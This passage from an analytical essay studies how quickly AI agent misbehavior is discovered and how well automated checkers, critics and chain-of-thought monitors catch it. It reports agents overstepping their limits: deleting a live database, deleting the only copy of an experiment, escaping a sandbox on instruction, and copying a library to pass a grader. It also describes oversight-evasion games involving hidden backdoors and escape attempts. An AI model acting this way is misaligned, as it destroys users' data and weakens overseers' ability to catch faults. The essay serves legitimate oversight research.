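Some agent incidents were discovered quickly. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. He noticed the missing data while he was still working with the agent. In March 2026, an incident involving an AI agent at Meta exposed data for about two hours. Someone must have noticed the problem within that time to end it.

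A third way for discovery to be fast is for the model to report what it did. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told an early version of its model Mythos to try to break out of a sandbox. The model succeeded and emailed a researcher, who learned of the escape when he read the email. This isn't a good guide to unauthorized escapes, because the model was doing what Anthropic had asked and had no reason to hide its success.

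The cases discovered quickly differ from those discovered slowly more in how visible the fault was than in how long or difficult the agent's task was. Building an app is long and fairly expert work, but anyone would notice a missing database. Listing large lakes is a short task, yet the fault in that case seems to have lasted about seven months.

### Whether costly checking caused the delays

The theory predicts that misbehavior will be discovered late when checking an agent's work takes a lot of time, skill or money. The Hugging Face incident doesn't clearly support this, because although the agents did expert work for days, the result of an ExploitGym task is easy to check. The agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and a program scores the answer. The copied software library was also graded automatically, so the agent needed no extra effort to get a wrong result from the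 grader.

These tests checked whether the agent's output was correct, but the misbehavior was in how it did the task. A quick, reliable test of the result can therefore miss misbehavior, and may even encourage it if the agent can pass by cheating and nobody checks the intermediate steps. This limits the earlier conclusion, that faults in long tasks should be discovered quickly when such a test exists, to faults in the result.

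In the cases with enough detail, other causes explain the delays better:

| Case | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|
| Messages and internet access, May to July | Evaluations without adequate monitoring, and warnings that didn't reach the right people |
| Takeover of the server | No visible failure for eight days |
| Tracing the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence |
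| File upload, October to May | Probably nobody reviewed the model's actions |
| Wiki posts | OpenAI knew but didn't disclose |

Task length and difficulty contributed mainly to the misbehavior itself, rather than to how long it took to discover. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to work. Longer tasks may therefore produce more misbehavior to discover, even if each instance takes no longer to find.

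Longer runs also produce longer logs, and METR's investigators could not read every step of the agent's work even with $400,000 in credits. So the theory may still be right about conduct, if "checking the work" includes reading how the agent did it. In these incidents, however, OpenAI had mostly not been monitoring the relevant logs for this kind of behavior, so the delays did not come from trying to read them in time and finding it too expensive. Wider monitoring could shorten such delays even if no one got better at judging expert work.

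Public incidents are also an unusual sample. Most of those in the table occurred in developers' own tests, where companies had removed some of the safeguards that customers get. Many were breaches of outside systems, which give another organization a reason to investigate and journalists a reason to write. The cases most like the long, silent, hard-to-check faults that the theory describes are the least likely to make the news. For example, if an agent at an accounting firm invents figures in a confidential report, the firm's client may never notice, and if somebody does, the firm has little reason to publicize the error.

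Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced breaches within about ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Some of them may have started looking for breaches, or decided to publish, because of it. The cluster of announcements is therefore weak evidence that agents had begun to misbehave more often or that their misbehavior was taking longer to discover.

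## Whether automated checkers keep pace with the work

People can't read every log that agents produce, but other AI systems might be able to. The main argument against expecting longer delays is that as models get better at the work, they also get better and faster at checking it. In the single-fault model, an automated checker makes it easy to raise *r*, the number of reviews. How much that shortens the delay depends on *d*, the share of faults the checker catches, and on whether anyone acts on its alarms.

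### What a checker can read

| What the checker reads | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished output | Little if a good test exists, otherwise the work of tracing claims to their sources | Misconduct on the way to a good result |
| The steps of the run | Reading a long log and telling harmless slips from serious ones | Mistakes that look reasonable at the time, and anything the log leaves out |
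| The model's written reasoning | A second model that reads along with every run | Intentions that the model doesn't write down |

A program can check a finished Lean proof almost perfectly, but little other work comes in a form that can be checked this way. Checking the output also doesn't show how the agent got its result, as with the software library that an OpenAI agent copied.

Checking steps as they happen can prevent a fault. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary of the sandbox. Users previously had to approve such actions themselves or give the agent full access. If the reviewing agent denies a harmful action, there is no discovery delay. But an agent that skipped a batch of billing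 records without leaving the sandbox wouldn't trigger a review.

### AI critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed code without help and took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

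CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones, though still more than unaided people did. The human reviewers therefore helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

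McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged. In about three-quarters of those cases, the reviewer didn't confirm a serious problem.

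These tests used short code. The critic couldn't look through a repository, and the researchers didn't test bugs spread across many lines. Still, the study suggests that checking is a partly separate skill that developers can train. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary model would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its main training run to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

Xie, Chen and colleagues later trained code critics without human supervision by rewarding feedback that helped another model correct its program (*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The critics also improved the work of models stronger than the one they trained with. This is encouraging for overseeing stronger systems, but only where researchers can test the corrected program.

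OpenAI then built a reviewer for everyday use, which can search the whole repository and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), its developers explain that they deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They weigh each possible comment roughly like this:

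value of a comment = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost for a person to check it − chance it is wrong × harm of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another half-hour of attention. If a real bug would waste ten hours, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 14% chance of being right. If the bug would waste two hours, the chance has to be at least 60%. A sensible reviewer will therefore leave many possible small faults unreported, and someone else will have to find them.

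By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human pull requests. In a set of known bugs, it found a larger share of the bugs in human code than of the bugs in Codex's code, and the gap widened when it had less computing power for reasoning.

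The set contained only bugs that people had already identified, so it can't show how well the reviewer catches bugs that people miss. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but they don't give a figure. As with the company that doubled its output, this is better evidence about faults that surface quickly than about silent ones.

### Finding the first mistake in a long run

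In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that agents made on their own in much longer work. They collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software (28 steps on average), worked in a computer terminal (33) or analyzed biological data (10). Some runs had as many as 200 steps.

A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision and wasn't just reading something, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake.

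About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so a user who glanced at the last few lines would have seen no sign of trouble. A careful reader might still have caught some of these failures at once by testing the finished work. When nothing had visibly broken, the agents noticed their own first mistake in only about one run in seven.

Some runs that the benchmark scored as solved contained serious faults. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. AI judges found an irreversible, destructive action in between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved, depending on the judge. Across all runs, the main judge found 65 unsafe actions, 77% of which a simple keyword search would have missed.

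Rahman, Kim and colleagues then asked six large models whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, which step was the first one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed software runs, naming the correct step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on failed terminal runs, with 32.3%. Models often came close. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of failed software runs but came within three steps in 49%, which may be near enough for a person to find the fault.

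A checker that can't find the exact step is still useful if it can tell which runs went wrong. The published scores imply these rates for two of the judges:

| Judge and type of run | Failed runs flagged | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 92% | 51% |

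Rahman, Kim and colleagues summarize detection with F1, a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best judges scored 70% on software and 88% on terminal work. Failed runs made up 51% of the software set and 75% of the terminal set, so a program that flagged every run would have scored 68% and 86%, only about two points lower.

These judges also had an advantage that a checker won't always have, because they included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, while the software and terminal runs came from agents based on earlier models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Stronger models have come out since and may be better judges, but they also do harder work that has to be checked.

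The evidence that accuracy falls with length is suggestive, but less certain than the paper implies. The best judge found the exact first mistake in 63% of the failed scientific runs, which were short, and in about half that share or less of the longer software and terminal runs. But these runs also differed in subject, and a short run has fewer steps to choose from. The paper states that errors are also largest on the longest runs within each subject, but the draft has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. The evidence also concerns locating the mistake rather than noticing that there was one.

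The more hopeful result comes from Scout, a model with four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Rahman, Kim and colleagues trained it on 1,904 labelled runs. They rewarded its step labels by multiplying two scores, one for catching wrong steps and one for leaving correct steps alone. If it called every step of a failed run correct, its labels therefore earned nothing. They report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in scientific runs, which it hadn't trained on.

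Using Scout to help choose the best of several attempts at a task also raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software repairs. The terminal set had only 89 tasks, so the gain there amounts to seven or eight tasks. Scout may have helped more on terminal tasks because most of its training runs were terminal runs. These results and the CriticGPT study suggest that developers can improve checking a good deal by training for it. Model size can help too, since larger models missed fewer planted bugs in the CriticGPT study.

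### When the checker is the same model

Companies usually want their best model to do the work, which leaves no stronger one to check it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, tested how well a model can check itself. The model attempted each task ten times. Then fresh copies of it, with access to the source files but not to the answer key, looked for errors in two ways:

- Where the attempts disagreed, one copy looked for evidence to settle the dispute.
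- Where all the attempts agreed, another copy looked for evidence that they were all wrong, or that they had all left something out.

In the paper's worked example, a task asks for a company's revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft, and a third gives 120 million from the final version. The first check uses the version history to select 120 million. All three attempts label the figure in dollars, but the second check shows that it is in euros. A majority vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

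The tasks came from five benchmarks of professional work, including banking, law, consulting, spreadsheets and code. With the checks and a round of corrections, the average score rose from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Giving the model the same files and tools but no procedure produced smaller gains. The paper doesn't break down its results by task length, so it can't show whether the method works less well on longer tasks.

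Choosing the best of ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and making corrections cost about three times as much. Producing the ten attempts cost more, roughly $40 per set, based on the more than $100,000 that Zhang and colleagues spent on about 26,000 attempts. That is cheap compared with a day of a lawyer's time, but expensive for a routine job that an agent would otherwise do once.

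The study also gives a rare measurement of how often separate attempts make the same mistake. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, Claude's ten attempts agreed on 917 of the 1,692 points in the answer key, and 34% of those agreed answers were wrong. All ten attempts were therefore wrong in the same way on about 310 points, or 18% of the total. If each attempt had independently been wrong half the time, all ten would have been wrong on only about one point in a thousand.

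Agreement among copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The checks also helped much less when the copies agreed. Choosing among ten attempts gained 0.6 points on tasks where all ten gave the same answer, but 6.1 points where they differed. The search for shared errors never rejected a point that every attempt had right. In about 70% of the cases where it let a shared error stand, it had confirmed a correct earlier result and missed an error in a later step.

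In the model by Catalini and colleagues, errors shared by agents and their checkers could cancel the benefit of automated checking. Shared errors were clearly common in this study, at least for the AI model and tasks it tested. But having the same AI model check the work still improved the results, so shared errors limited the benefit without canceling it. The study doesn't show whether the problem gets worse as AI models improve, which the pessimistic conclusion requires.

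Blind spots can also shrink once someone knows about them. Zhang and colleagues let Claude study graded failures and write itself new checking instructions. On tasks it hadn't seen, Claude scored 6.8 points higher with these instructions than with human-written ones on one benchmark, and 3.7 points higher on another. Among other things, it learned not to treat a calculation as confirmed just because it matched earlier attempts. This kind of learning requires a grader who already knows the right answer, so it does little for faults that nobody has discovered.

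### What false alarms cost

Someone still has to confirm most alarms, and that can use up much of the time the checker saves. Half or more of the runs in the tests had failed, but agents doing real work might fail much less often. Suppose a company gives agents 1,000 jobs and 2% of the results are faulty. A checker with GPT-5.5's detection and false-alarm rates on software runs would catch about 16 of the 20 faulty results but also flag about 540 sound ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

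If each alarm took 50 minutes to review, as the code in the 2024 study did, people would spend about 460 hours finding those 16 faults, compared with about 830 hours to read all 1,000 results. The checker would cut the work by less than half, and few reviewers would still be reading closely after a hundred false alarms.

A checker set to flag less would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults. OpenAI made this trade-off for its code reviewer. Better models may reduce both false alarms and missed faults, as OpenAI reports GPT-5.1-Codex did compared with GPT-5. But if the number of jobs grows tenfold and the false alarm rate only halves, people will have five times as many false alarms to deal with.

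Having automated checkers confirm each other's alarms saves human time, but the checkers can still make the same mistakes. Greenblatt found that his AI reviewers often accepted the first model's misleading write-up, and another reviewer with the same weakness wouldn't have helped much.

### When the worker is more capable than its checker

A company might use a weaker but more trusted model to watch a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success changes with the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player beats another:

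chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of the overseen model − rating of the overseer) ÷ 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals that of the model trying to evade it, and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game, then compared these with its general ability, measured by how often people prefer its replies on Chatbot Arena.

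"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a model role-plays an attempt to escape from its developer while another tries to stop it.

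More capable models were generally better overseers. Among the models being overseen, stronger ones were hardly better at winning debates or escaping in the wargame. In Backdoor Code, however, they improved faster than their overseers did, because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. They were no more likely than weaker models to get a working backdoor past the overseer.

Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens if trusted models oversee slightly stronger ones, which then oversee stronger ones still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and intermediate steps help only when the task favors the overseer. Suppose the most capable model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, for a combined 6%.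 If the task gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, for a combined 58%.

At a rating gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These estimates use the ratings from the games and the best number of steps. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge who picked at random would be right half the time. The chances generally fell as the gap grew.

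The games don't resemble ordinary work very closely. The researchers told the models to deceive, whereas an agent that skips records usually isn't trying to outwit anyone. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and a model that can role-play an escape may not be able to carry one out. Each game also ends with a winner, while a real overseer who misses a problem may still find it later. The results are a warning about using a much weaker checker against a model that is trying to evade it, but they don't show how often checkers catch today's agents.

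### How long written reasoning will stay useful

A checker that is weaker than the model it monitors can still recognize a plan to cheat if the model writes that plan down in its reasoning. OpenAI's claim that it would now catch the Hugging Face attack earlier depends on this.

Developers try not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, because a model could learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models, then investigated and concluded that this probably had little effect on how well monitors could read that reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds the evidence fairly reassuring, and its author writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

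In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less useful for monitoring. Companies can therefore monitor more runs while learning less from each one. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches 80% of misbehavior immediately, and the rest takes 200 days to surface. The average delay is then 40 days. If the catch rate drops to 40%, the average delay rises to 120 days, even if the monitor still reads all of the reasoning.

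### When better models shorten the delay

Suppose an automated checker reviews all work once, as soon as it is finished, and catches 60% of faults. If people or ordinary use have a 1% chance each day of exposing each fault it missed, those faults take an average of 100 days to discover. The average delay across all faults, including those caught immediately, is 40 days. In general, this average is the share of faults the checker misses divided by the daily chance of discovering each remaining fault.

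Now suppose a better model takes on more specialized work, in which faults are half as likely to surface on any given day. Even if the checker also improves and catches 70% of faults, the average delay rises to 60 days. The checker would have to catch 80% to keep the delay at 40 days. The delay shortens only if the share of faults that checkers miss falls faster than the daily chance that anyone else will find them.

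Automated checkers are most likely to keep pace where they can compare the work with something outside the model, such as a test, a source file or a record of which websites an agent contacted. More capable models can run more of these comparisons, including on work that nobody used to check. In most of the 2026 incidents, almost nobody was reading the logs, so even a mediocre checker could have made a large difference. If companies keep adding such checks and act on the alarms, they should discover unauthorized access, invented sources and deleted files sooner.

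Delays in discovery are more likely to lengthen in work that depends on expert judgment, where there may be no quick test and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake. The faults Nguyen and Africa found in the two AI-written papers are of this kind. A checker trained on known faults may help, but experts have to find those faults first, and they have less reason to look when an automated review finds nothing wrong.

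Trębacz and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance a serious risk. In the earlier example of a long code change, the average delay was 67 days with occasional human reviews and 200 days without them. If a team replaces those reviews with a single automated check that catches 60% of faults, the average rises to 80 days. The check would have to catch two-thirds of faults to match the human reviews. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes the goal as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. These studies don't test how well each successive model checks the hardest work of its own generation, so they can't show which ability is growing faster.
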